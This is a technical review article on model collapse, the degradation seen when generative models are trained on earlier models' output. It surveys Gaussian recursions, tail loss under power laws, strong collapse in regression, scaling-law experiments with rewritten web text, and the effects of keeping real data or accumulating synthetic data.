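# When Does Training on AI-Generated Data Cause Model Collapse? Theory and Scaling Laws

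## How a model trained on model output degrades, and what "collapse" means

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when generative models train on the output of earlier generative models. A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, learns the distribution of a set of examples and produces new examples like them. Output used for training is called synthetic data, to distinguish it from real data, which come from people or from measurement. Model collapse became a pressing concern in the early 2020s because developers gather much of their training data from the web, and a growing part of the web is synthetic. Some developers also use synthetic data on purpose when real data are scarce or private.

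Developers train a model on a dataset, train the next model on samples from the first, and repeat. Each round is one generation. No model is perfect, so each generation inherits some errors from the one before. Researchers disagree about whether those errors accumulate or level off, and about what it takes to stop them.

### The first reports

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the phenomenon widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), an earlier version of which had circulated since 2023. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, the model then generated the next 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on through nine generations.

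Test error, a model's average error on real data, rose. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. In a second run, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the real data, and performance fell only a little, though that run also made ten passes over the data instead of five.

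The experiment used beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations, which narrows the output at every generation, however large the dataset. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of training on text sampled at random from the model.

Shumailov and colleagues blamed three kinds of error:

- A model sees only a finite sample, and rare items may be missing from it by chance. This is sampling error, which they considered the main cause. It disappears as the sample grows.
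- The model may be too limited to represent the true distribution. A single bell curve cannot reproduce data with two humps. Alone, this error does its damage once, because the next bell curve fits the first one exactly.
- The training procedure may miss the best available fit, even with unlimited data.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still explain collapse in these terms.

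### What goes into the next training set

The loop has several versions. Under replacement, each model trains only on the output of the model before it, so real data disappear after the first generation. Under accumulation, new synthetic data join all the earlier data, real and synthetic. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. If every generation adds the same amount of data under accumulation, real data make up 1/k of the training set at generation k, a share that tends to zero even though every real example stays in the set.

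A fixed mix keeps the share of real data constant across generations. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version in which every generation trains on the same n real samples plus λn samples from the newest model. Real data make up 1/(1 + λ) of the total, so replacement is the limit as λ grows without bound.

Shumailov and colleagues described a general loop that gives weight α to the newest model's output, β to the previous generation's data and γ to the original data. Their mathematical results cover only replacement, where β and γ are zero. The article first printed the wrong pair of weights, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*.

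Much of the later theory concerns scaling laws, which are formulas for how test error falls as the training set or the model grows. A common form is E + A·n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and A and b are constants fitted to experiments. Halving the removable part of the error takes four times as much data when b = 0.5, and about a thousand times as much when b = 0.1. Developers use these formulas to judge whether a larger training run is worth its cost, so synthetic data that lowered b or raised E would matter even if no model ever broke down.

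### A worked example: the Gaussian loop

The simplest continuous case uses a Gaussian (bell curve), which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. We start with a Gaussian of variance σ², draw n samples, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw n new samples from the Gaussian with those estimates, and repeat. This is replacement. Because the model has exactly the right form, the only error is sampling error.

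Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write out the recursion. If vₖ is the variance at generation k, then

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ × C/(n − 1),

where C is a fresh draw from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables. The average of C is n − 1, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. The expected variance therefore stays at σ² forever, as one would hope from an unbiased estimate.

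In each individual run, however, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, because percentage changes that average to zero still compound to a loss. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the starting amount. If the multiplier is 1 + x, where x has mean 0 and variance 2/(n − 1), then its logarithm averages about −1/(n − 1), since log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. Logarithms add up over generations, so the typical variance is multiplied by about exp(−1/(n − 1)) each generation.

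With n = 100, a typical run has exp(−500/99), or about 0.6%, of its original variance left after 500 generations. The average over all runs is still 100% because roughly one run in eighteen has more variance than it started with, and some have many times more.

Bertrand and colleagues prove the collapse for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. They show in their Proposition 1 that the expected standard deviation (with several dimensions, the expected square root of the covariance matrix) after t generations is at most αᵗ times the original, for some α below 1. α approaches 1 as the sample size n grows, so larger samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it. In one dimension, α is about 1 − 1/(4n). With n = 100, the expected standard deviation after 500 generations is 28% of the original.

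Suresh and colleagues derive from this a timescale proportional to n. For n = 100, their bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. The bound is loose, since a typical run loses that much after about 460 generations.

Each refit also moves the mean by a random amount with variance vₖ/n. Since the expected value of vₖ is always σ², the expected squared drift grows by σ²/n per generation, and with n = 100 it reaches 5σ² after 500 generations. This average, too, comes mostly from the few runs whose variance has grown. In a typical run, the steps shrink along with the variance, and the mean settles, usually within about one original standard deviation of where it began.

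A table of word frequencies, unlike a Gaussian, has discrete rare items that it can lose. Suppose each generation re-estimates the table from n sampled words. A word that appears once in one sample has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next, and a word that drops out can never return. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with c occurrences in the original corpus survives k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k). A word with 100 occurrences is almost certain to survive ten generations, and has at least a 63% chance of surviving a hundred. The tail, meaning the rare items that are individually improbable but matter together, disappears first. Common words last so long that Suresh and colleagues consider forgetting slow if samples are large and estimates are close to optimal.

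That slowness also depends on unbiased sampling. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied a Gaussian loop in which each generation samples from a deliberately narrowed version of the model, much as people pick out their best AI images to publish. If the narrowing multiplies the variance by 0.9 each time, less than 1% is left after 44 generations, however large n is. In the paper's experiments with image generators, biased sampling preserved the quality of individual images but made diversity fall faster.

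### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions, with some papers using more than one. Three play little role in the theory: a "catastrophic" rise in test error (few authors say how large), the loss or blurring of whole clusters of data, and the appearance of outputs unlike any real data. The other five express four ideas, counting vanishing variance and vanishing tails as one.

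- Collapse is any rise in test error over what real data alone would give. By this standard a model that is permanently 1% worse has collapsed.
- Collapse is test error that grows without bound as generations pass. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use this definition in their theory. It ignores speed and size: an error that creeps up forever counts, and one that triples and then stays put does not.
- Collapse is the disappearance of variance or of tails. It concerns what the model can produce, and average test error may barely register it, since each rare item contributes so little to the average.
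- Collapse is a change in the scaling law, so that extra data helps less than it would if the data were real. One generation of synthetic data can be enough, as in the power-law model of lost tails.

The Gaussian loop meets the first three definitions, but whether it meets the fourth is arguable. The expected squared error of the estimated mean is σ²/n after one fit to real data and kσ²/n after k fits in the loop. The error after k fits still falls as 1/n, but it is k times as large as after one fit.

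The same loop shows how easily one definition stands in for another. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of tails, and late collapse as convergence to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Their Gaussian theorem proves that the variance vanishes, and also that the expected distance between the model and the original distribution goes to infinity. A reader might suppose that the shrinking variance causes the growing distance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes it. (They also write that the variance's contribution to the distance goes to zero. It actually levels off at a positive constant, which leaves their point intact.)

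They make a similar observation about the language-model experiment in the 2023 version of the work. Test error rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. This is collapse if the definition includes any rise in error, but not if it requires error to grow without bound.

For this reason, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same image-model result. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, in a loop that kept the real photographs and added synthetic ones. They measured the distance between generated and real images with a standard score, the Fréchet inception distance. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the score doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser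 and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to definitions, because one group counted any rise in error as collapse and the other counted only a rise without limit. Schaeffer co-wrote both the survey and the Gerstgrasser paper, so the account is not neutral, but it fits what the two groups wrote. It omits that Alemohammad and colleagues formally define their condition as a distance from the real data that grows with the number of generations. A distance that has stopped growing no longer meets that definition, but their experiment ran for only about half a dozen generations, too few to tell a plateau from very slow growth.

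## The case that synthetic data breaks scaling laws

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Tale of Tails* that training on ten times as much text may hardly reduce test error if the extra text is synthetic. Their argument requires only one generation of training on synthetic data.

### How a missing tail stops improvement

Suppose the world consists of separate items, such as words, facts or skills, ranked from most to least common. Item i turns up with probability pᵢ proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a power law. Each item has one correct answer. The learner, which Dohmatob and colleagues take from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, only memorizes. It is right about every item it has seen at least once and wrong about all the others. Its test error is therefore the total probability of the items missing from its training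 set.

In a sample of T real examples, item i appears about T·pᵢ times. Items with a probability well above 1/T almost certainly appear, and items well below it mostly don't. The boundary lies near rank T^(1/β). Integrating x^(−β) from any rank m to infinity shows that the items beyond m have a total probability of order m^(−(β−1)). Setting m = T^(1/β) gives an error of order

T^(−(β−1)/β) = T^(−(1−1/β)).

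This is the scaling law for clean data. With β = 3/2 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Now let a generator supply the examples, and suppose that it never produces anything beyond rank k. The learner cannot see those items however many examples it collects. Up to constants, its error is

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term is a floor on the error. The two terms are equal at T = k^β, and beyond that point more synthetic data barely help. With β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the floor is about 0.03 and the terms are equal at about 32,000 examples. (Including the constants changes the floor only slightly, because the items beyond rank 1,000 hold 2.4% of the probability.) A million real examples would bring the error down to about 0.01.

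Generators drop rare items for two reasons. The first is that many use sampling methods that exclude them. In top-p sampling, for example, a language model picks only from the most likely next words, whose probabilities add up to a fixed share such as 90%. The second is that even a generator without such a filter has a finite training set. If it was trained on T₀ real examples, its training set lacks most items beyond rank T₀^(1/β), so k is about T₀^(1/β) and the floor is of order T₀^(−(1−1/β)). A learner trained directly on the T₀ real examples has an error of the same order. In this model, a generator can pass on only what its training data contained, and synthetic data stop helping once there are about as many synthetic examples as real examples used to train the generator.

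A small share of real data eventually ends the plateau. If a share r of the examples is real, the missing items still appear, but more slowly, and Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the error starts to fall again at about T = k^β/r. In the example, with 2% real data, the plateau ends near 1.6 million examples. After that, the error is of order (rT)^(−(1−1/β)). Since rT is the number of real examples, training on those alone would give an error of the same order, and the other 98% of the training set adds almost nothing.

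Synthetic data help more when real data are scarce. A learner with 1,000 real examples has an error of about 0.1, and examples from this generator can reduce that to about 0.03.

A developer could also buy real examples of only the missing items. Dohmatob and colleagues show that this restores the scaling law if the purchased data starts right at the cutoff. They call the data "worthless" if it starts at a fixed multiple of k, because a floor of the same order remains. That is too harsh as practical advice, since in the example, buying everything beyond rank 2,000 lowers the floor by about 70%, even though ranks 1,001 to 2,000 remain uncovered.

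### Whether every generation adds the same loss

Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to a loop in which each generation trains on T₀ examples generated by the previous one. They argue that every generation adds another floor term, so the error after g generations is of order T^(−c) + g·T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β and T is the size of the last training set.

Suresh and colleagues' work on how long words survive shows that this linear growth is only an upper bound. They prove that an item with c₀ original occurrences survives g generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−c₀/g), which is roughly its chance of appearing in a single sample of T₀/g examples. Using T₀/g as the sample size in the clean scaling law gives a lost probability of order at most (g/T₀)^c, which grows as g^c. For rare items they also prove a nearly matching bound in the other direction, so the lost probability does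 grow as g^c as long as g is small compared with the square root of T₀.

With β = 3/2, the loss after eight generations is about twice the loss after one, compared with eight times under the linear formula. Growth is slower because the items most at risk disappear early, and those that survive have usually become more common. Collapse therefore sets in later: if T₀ is 1,000 times T, the accumulated loss overtakes the ordinary error after about 1,000 generations, instead of about 10 with linear growth.

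Growth starts out linear if every generation deliberately discards part of the tail. Cutting the least likely 5% each time removes 5% of the original probability after one generation and about 23% after five.

### Thinner tails

A generator may also keep every item but produce the rare ones too seldom. A common cause is temperature, a setting τ that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all to add up to 1. The power law i^(−β) becomes i^(−β/τ). A temperature below 1 therefore gives a larger exponent, β′ = β/τ, and a thinner tail. (Several passages of *A Tale of Tails* have the signs reversed, with larger exponents for longer tails and temperatures above 1 for narrowing.)

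T synthetic examples now cover ranks up to about T^(1/β′), and the real probability beyond that rank is of order T^(−(β−1)/β′). The error has no floor if the generator has learned the whole tail, but it falls more slowly. With β = 3/2 and τ = 0.9, the exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.30, and halving the error takes ten times as much data instead of eight times.

### Tests on Llama 2 and on arithmetic

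Dohmatob and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's Llama 2 7B language model. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into about 2.2 million blocks of 128 tokens. A fine-tuned model generated the last 32 tokens of each block from the first 96. They then fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on these synthetic endings, used the resulting model to generate the next dataset, and repeated this.

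The model still learned from the first synthetic dataset, but its test error fell less with added data than when it trained on real endings. The second dataset was much less useful. Mixing in 2% real data at every generation removed much of the damage, and test error leveled off and then fell again, roughly as predicted.

The generator used top-p sampling at 90%, which cuts off the tail, and a temperature of 0.9, which thins it. The experiment therefore can't show how much damage unfiltered sampling would do. In the paper's simulations with pairs of words, collapse was mild without filtering and much worse with top-p sampling.

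Arithmetic offers a cleaner test because every question has one right answer. Small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can learn to find the greatest common divisor of two integers from their digits. They learn new divisors, which Dohmatob and colleagues treat as skills, in bursts. When a model hasn't learned the correct divisor, it gives the largest one it has learned that divides the correct answer. For example, a model working in base 10 answers 10 for 210 and 140, although the correct answer is 70.

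The researchers trained such models on 300 million correct examples, used them to label new pairs of integers, and trained new models on those labels. At first, the new models learned faster than models trained on correct labels. In base 1000, they had learned 22 divisors after 60 million examples, compared with 13. But they never exceeded the 22 learned by the model that generated their labels, while models trained on correct labels reached 33 after a billion examples. In base 4913, the corresponding figures were 17 and 31.

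Mixing in correct labels helped in some cases. With 27% of the labels generated, five of ten runs in base 1000 eventually learned a divisor that the generator didn't know. With 73% generated, no run did so in any of the three bases tested, although most experiments ran to about three billion examples. Dohmatob and colleagues suspect that they stopped training too early.

A simpler reason may be that the theorem assumes a generator omits hard cases, whereas this one answers them wrongly. If 73% of the examples whose true answer is 70 carry the label 10, then 10 is the best guess, and further training won't change that.

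Dohmatob and colleagues limit the full recovery to tasks with one fixed answer per question, but ordinary text allows many continuations. A model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text learns the mixture, so its error can't fall below a level set by the distance between the mixture and real text.

### A fixed offset in the training data

Linear regression allows exact calculations of such effects. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) studies a loop in which each generation fits a linear rule with d coefficients to T₀ examples and then labels the next generation's data. Each fit adds an independent error of about σ²d/T₀, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. These errors add up, so in this setting the total grows linearly with the number of generations. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T₀ = 10,000, ten generations add about 0.1. *Screening Collapse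 under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) extends this kind of loop to the earlier step of choosing which variables to use.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies a single training set that mixes real and synthetic examples, without the loop. Real labels follow one linear rule, and synthetic labels follow a slightly different one. The difference between the rules is fixed, however many synthetic examples the developer collects. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' labels before noise (the paper's Definition 1 divides this quantity by d), and let p be the synthetic share of the n training examples.

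With plenty of data, the fitted rule settles a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. Its predictions are off by p times the offset, which contributes p²c² to the squared error. The total is about

σ²d/n + p²c².

The exact result has a further term of about p(1 − p)c²d/n, which vanishes as n grows.

With σ² = c² = 1 and d = 100, a 1% synthetic share sets a floor of 0.0001 on the error. The ordinary error, σ²d/n, does not fall to that level until there are a million examples. At 100,000 examples, the synthetic data increase the error by a tenth. A 10% share sets a floor of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples.

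The collapse is called "strong" because any constant share of synthetic data, however small, eventually stops the model from improving. The theorem concerns a fixed offset in one round of training. It does not cover sampling error or errors that build up over generations.

Adding synthetic data can also lower the error when real data is scarce. With the same values of σ², c² and d, training on 200 real examples alone gives an error of 1.0, and adding 200 synthetic ones lowers it to 0.67. With 2,000 real examples, adding 2,000 synthetic ones raises the error from 0.05 to 0.28.

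Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces both their harm and their benefit. Suppose a developer fits one rule to the real data and another to the synthetic data, then averages them with weight q on the synthetic rule. The floor becomes q²c², so the best q shrinks toward zero as real data accumulate. For 2,000 real examples and unlimited synthetic ones, the best weight is about 5%, which lowers the error only from 0.053 to 0.050. Dohmatob and colleagues likewise conclude that weighting restores the scaling law only if it eventually removes nearly all the synthetic data.

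The analysis of model size passes the inputs through m random features, a simplified model of a neural network whose size grows with m. When the offset is large, the damage is generally worse in bigger models. This can reverse once m exceeds the number of training examples. Beyond that point, extra size may lower the error floor but does not remove it.

They also report that experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, confirm the theory. The experiments used BabiStories, a collection of short stories that another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, had written, so even the "real" data were synthetic in origin. The theory allows for this because it defines real data as data that match the test distribution, whatever their source.

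### What measured scaling laws show

Developers of large language models rarely have training data that match the test distribution. They train on web text but also want good results on encyclopedias, code and exam questions. Web text, like synthetic text, is therefore offset from the test distribution, and adding synthetic text may partly correct that offset.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. It compared unfiltered web text with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model: rephrased web pages, and textbook chapters the model composed itself. It measured test error on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles. Each model went through a single round of training on synthetic data.

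The results depended on the kind of synthetic text. At larger data budgets, training on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same test error five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Textbook chapters did worse than web text when they made up all or two thirds of the training data, but a mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

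Kang and colleagues also estimated E, the error that would remain with unlimited data and model size. It was lower for nearly every mixture than for web text alone, whereas strong collapse would imply a higher E. However, these estimates may be unreliable, because textbook chapters alone also received a lower E than web text, even though models trained on them did notably worse at the sizes tested.

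Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, went up to 22 billion parameters. Their synthetic data were web pages that SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had rewritten as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. When natural text is plentiful, their scaling law is

A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R),

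where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the share of rewrites. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the power law of items.) As in the regression formula, the synthetic share changes only the floor. But the fitted floor was lowest at about 33% rewrites, where it lay 0.08 bits per byte below the floor for natural text. Bits per byte is a measure of test error, so lower is better. In the largest runs, 32% rewrites gave 0.983 and natural text alone gave 1.061.

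The predicted plateau did not appear in the larger runs that Roberts and colleagues tested. They fitted their law to smaller runs and used it to forecast the error of runs with 33 times as much computation, on about 74 billion tokens. The training data was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewrites. In all four cases, the measured error was about 1% below the forecast.

This fits with the theory, because in their derivation of E(R) the floor depends on the distance between the test text and the training mixture. If the test text has the same distribution as the natural training text, the best share of rewrites is zero, as in *Strong Model Collapse*. Results on individual sources agree fairly well with this. On C4, a collection of web pages, the fitted best share was zero, and 32% rewrites raised the error only from 0.827 to 0.828. On programming languages, which are rare in the natural training data,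 the error fell from 1.106 to 0.694. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code, so some of the average gain probably comes from knowledge that the natural data lacked.

That can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural data to 5 billion tokens and trained the rewriter on the same text. The rewriter had as many parameters as the final model, and its only outside help was 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model. At the largest budget, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on repeated natural text reached 1.24 at its best checkpoint, before it overfitted. With 47% rewrites, it finished at 1.18.

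This gain would be impossible in the memorizing model of *A Tale of Tails*, because the rewrites contain almost nothing new. But that model needs to see each item only once, while a language model does not absorb everything in one reading, so a reworded page gives it another chance to learn the same material.

Rewriting may also protect the tail, because a rewriter starts from a real page each time, so rare topics still reach the training set. Kang and colleagues' textbook generator had much less real text to work from and relied more on what it had learned in training. Its output did worst, as one would expect if it had lost more of the tail.

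Other studies did find plateaus. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin et al., 2025) found that gains from synthetic mathematical text leveled off near 300 billion tokens. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes tests in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned the contents of a fixed set of documents from up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Accuracy leveled off with every existing method, even when a stronger model wrote the data. A limited source would produce such plateaus in the memorizing model too. But every scaling law with a floor flattens eventually, including those for real data, so a plateau alone does not show that synthetic data caused it.

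## The case that keeping real data prevents collapse

The worst theoretical results come from training loops that discard the real data after the first generation. If the real data stay in the training set, the error can remain bounded no matter how many generations follow. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for a loop with a constant share of real data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues for linear regression with a share that shrinks toward zero.

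### A constant share of real data

Bertrand and colleagues use the fixed mix described earlier, with λ synthetic examples for every real one, and each round fine-tunes the previous model. They begin by assuming unlimited data, which removes sampling error. They then ask whether a model that starts near the best one gets closer to it each round. The best model is the one, among those the architecture can represent, that gives real data the highest likelihood. The answer depends on three quantities:

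- ε is the distance between the best model's distribution and the real one. It is zero if the architecture can represent the real distribution exactly.
- α measures how sharply the likelihood of real data falls as the parameters move away from the best model. This is the curvature of the likelihood at its peak.
- L limits how much the curvature can change from one data point to another nearby.

Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the model converges to the best one if

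λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

(The paper's conclusion prints the limit as 1, but the proof requires 1/2.)

The condition works because each round's new model lands between the best model, where the likelihood of the real data peaks, and the previous model, where the likelihood of the synthetic data peaks. If the model has a single parameter, and the likelihoods have curvature a for the real data and b for the synthetic data, the new model lands a fraction λb/(a + λb) of the way from the best model to the previous one. That fraction is below 1, so the distance to the best model shrinks each round.

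L and ε limit how far b can exceed a, since b/a is at most 1 + Lε/α. For models with many parameters, the proof uses a more conservative bound. Each round multiplies the distance by at most about q/(1 − q), where q = λ(1 + Lε/α), and this factor is below 1 when q is below 1/2. If Lε/α = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, then q = 0.3 and each round reduces the distance to at most about 43% of its previous value. After five rounds, less than 2% of the original distance remains.

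Theorem 2 covers finite samples, where each round adds a new error of order 1/√n, plus any error left by the training procedure. Later rounds shrink these errors. If each round leaves 43% of the earlier error, the total never exceeds 1.75 times the error of one round, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes, without proof, that training on a finite sample gives parameters close to those that unlimited data would give.

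These guarantees are local, meaning they hold only if the first model is already close enough to the best one, and the theorem does not give the required distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in the one-parameter calculation the distance shrinks for every finite λ. The Gaussian loop rules out only an infinite λ. The analysis also assumes that training finds the likelihood peak nearest to the previous model, which is plausible for fine-tuning but not for training from scratch.

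Bertrand and colleagues tested the loop on EDM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals, the model was stable for every λ up to 1. On FFHQ-64, a set of 70,000 small photographs of faces, it was stable only for λ below 0.5. Training on synthetic data alone diverged on both datasets.

The CIFAR-10 result confirms that the condition isn't necessary, since λ = 1 is at least twice what the theorem allows. The face result's apparent match with the theory may be a coincidence, because the threshold depends on ε, L and α, and the experiments give no values for them. Both experiments fine-tuned models already trained on real data, so they provide little evidence about training from scratch.

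### Why accumulation bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyze accumulation in linear regression. Each generation contributes a batch of T examples with the same inputs and new labels. The true rule has coefficients w*, and the rule fitted at generation k has coefficients wₖ. Fitting one batch recovers the rule that labeled it, plus a random error eₖ caused by noise in the labels. One such error adds, on average,

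V = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

to the squared test error, with d coefficients and noise variance σ² as before.

Under replacement, wₖ = wₖ₋₁ + eₖ, which gives the linear growth already described: a test error of kV after k generations.

Under accumulation, the model fits all k batches together. Because the batches share the same inputs, this joint fit is the average of k separate fits. The fits to the first k − 1 batches average to wₖ₋₁, since that is how the previous model was obtained. The newest batch on its own gives wₖ₋₁ + eₖ, and it has a weight of 1/k. Therefore

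wₖ = wₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The squared errors now add up to V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds V·π²/6, or about 1.64V.

Suppose d = 100, T = 10,000 and σ² = 1, so that V is about 0.0101. After 20 generations, the test error is about 0.20 under replacement and 0.016 under accumulation. Under accumulation, it would never exceed 0.017.

In this loop, the model keeps all of its early errors and stops drifting only because each new batch is a smaller share of the training set than the last. With a constant share of real data, the model instead moves back toward the truth.

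Part of the advantage comes from having more data. If generation k trains on k times T examples, all from the newest model, the test error is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k). That comes to 0.036 after 20 generations, so larger training sets account for most of the improvement over replacement in this example. But this sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of k, while keeping the old data bounds the error.

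### Tests of accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the real data. The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, began with a test error of 1.82. By the fourth generation, the error had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. When the training set grew to the same size as under accumulation but contained only synthetic text, the error was 2.18. Models with up to 125 million parameters showed the same contrast between replacement and accumulation.

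The improvement under accumulation partly reflects longer training. Each model made one pass over its data, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. In a test on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the error by 0.28 when models made one pass and by only 0.12 when they made three.

Results for other kinds of model were less uniform. Under accumulation, test error stayed roughly flat over eight generations for a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules. Test error kept rising for variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces they generated still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. If collapse is defined as losing the tails of the distribution, accumulation did not prevent it in the autoencoders.

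Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, extended the comparison to the Gaussian loop. They proved that with 100 samples per generation, the expected variance under accumulation settles at 98.4% of the original, and the expected squared drift of the mean settles at 1.6% of the original variance. The expected variance alone is weak evidence against collapse, because it never falls under replacement either, but the fitted variances in their simulations also leveled off.

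Full accumulation requires more computation each generation because the training set keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all data in a common pool but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. By generation 20, only about one example in 20 is real. They tested this on Gaussians, linear regression, kernel density estimation (a smoothing method), and both pretraining and fine-tuning of language models. In all five cases, test error was between that of replacement and that of full accumulation, and it usually leveled off.

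Linear regression shows why a plateau is possible. Each new batch changes the pool's average by a shrinking amount, so the pool settles down. Each model adds sampling error from its own small training set, but this error doesn't build up because the next model draws a new sample from the pool.

### Conditions on the model and the estimator

Linear regression and Gaussians are unusually well-behaved models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study accumulation for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. They prove that with T examples per generation, the parameters after k generations are still within a distance of order 1/√T of the truth, with high probability, even though only 1/k of the data is real. T must grow with k, but only about as fast as the fourth power of log k, so going from a thousand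 generations to a million raises the required T by a factor of less than 16.

The proof follows the regression argument. The likelihood of the accumulated data curves more sharply as batches are added, so the step at generation k shrinks as 1/k, and the squared steps have a finite sum. This requires the likelihood to vary smoothly with the parameters and to have a clear peak at the true parameters. Barzilai and Shamir consider their assumptions mostly realistic for neural networks, at least approximately. The assumption of a clear peak is doubtful, because large networks usually have many parameter settings that produce the same output.

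Without such assumptions, accumulation can fail immediately. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of models for which the first fit, to real data, is excellent, but the second, to real and synthetic data together, is often badly wrong. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A parameter whose true value is zero controls how much probability the model places between 2 and 3, some of it in a narrow spike. The first fit sets this parameter slightly above zero because the largest real value falls just short of 1. The model then has about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one synthetic value between 2 and 3. If it does, the next fit can achieve an enormous likelihood by placing the spike on that value, which requires making the parameter large.

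This example requires a different family for each sample size. In another construction, a single family collapses at every sample size, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as log log T. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and think collapse this fast is unlikely unless small shifts in the parameters cause abrupt changes, as they do here.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, calculate how much data a training loop needs to avoid collapse if it keeps no old data. For the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, each generation adds an error of one over its sample size. If the sample size at generation t grows faster than t, for instance as t^1.1, the total error stays finite. Doubling the sample size each generation limits the total to twice the error of the first fit.

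These figures assume that the errors point in random directions and partly cancel. Xu and colleagues also consider an estimator that always errs in the same direction, by one over the square root of the sample size. The sample must then grow faster than t². In the unbiased case, accumulation needs far less new synthetic data, only a constant amount per generation.

### Several models, and unequal weights

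Real data may not protect a model that also learns from other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. They count real data and models that no longer update as stable sources. A group of models collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model that a path of arrows leads to from that group.

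In one of their examples, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three. The three isolated models behave like a replacement loop, so their errors grow without limit. The fourth also collapses, even if 99% of its data are real, because the other 1% carries those growing errors. Conversely, a model that trains only on synthetic data is safe if all of that data can be traced back to stable sources.

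The theorem assumes that every arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data and that training sets don't grow too fast. Under its definition, a model collapses when its error, divided by the error of a model trained on the same number of real examples, grows without bound.

Even where accumulation works, weighting all examples equally may be a poor use of the data. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) show this for estimating a mean in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. If no new real data arrive after the first batch, equal weighting leads to the familiar error of π²/6 times that of the first fit. Using only the first batch keeps the error the same as that of the first fit. In this setting, accumulation limits the damage from synthetic data, but leaving the synthetic data out is better.

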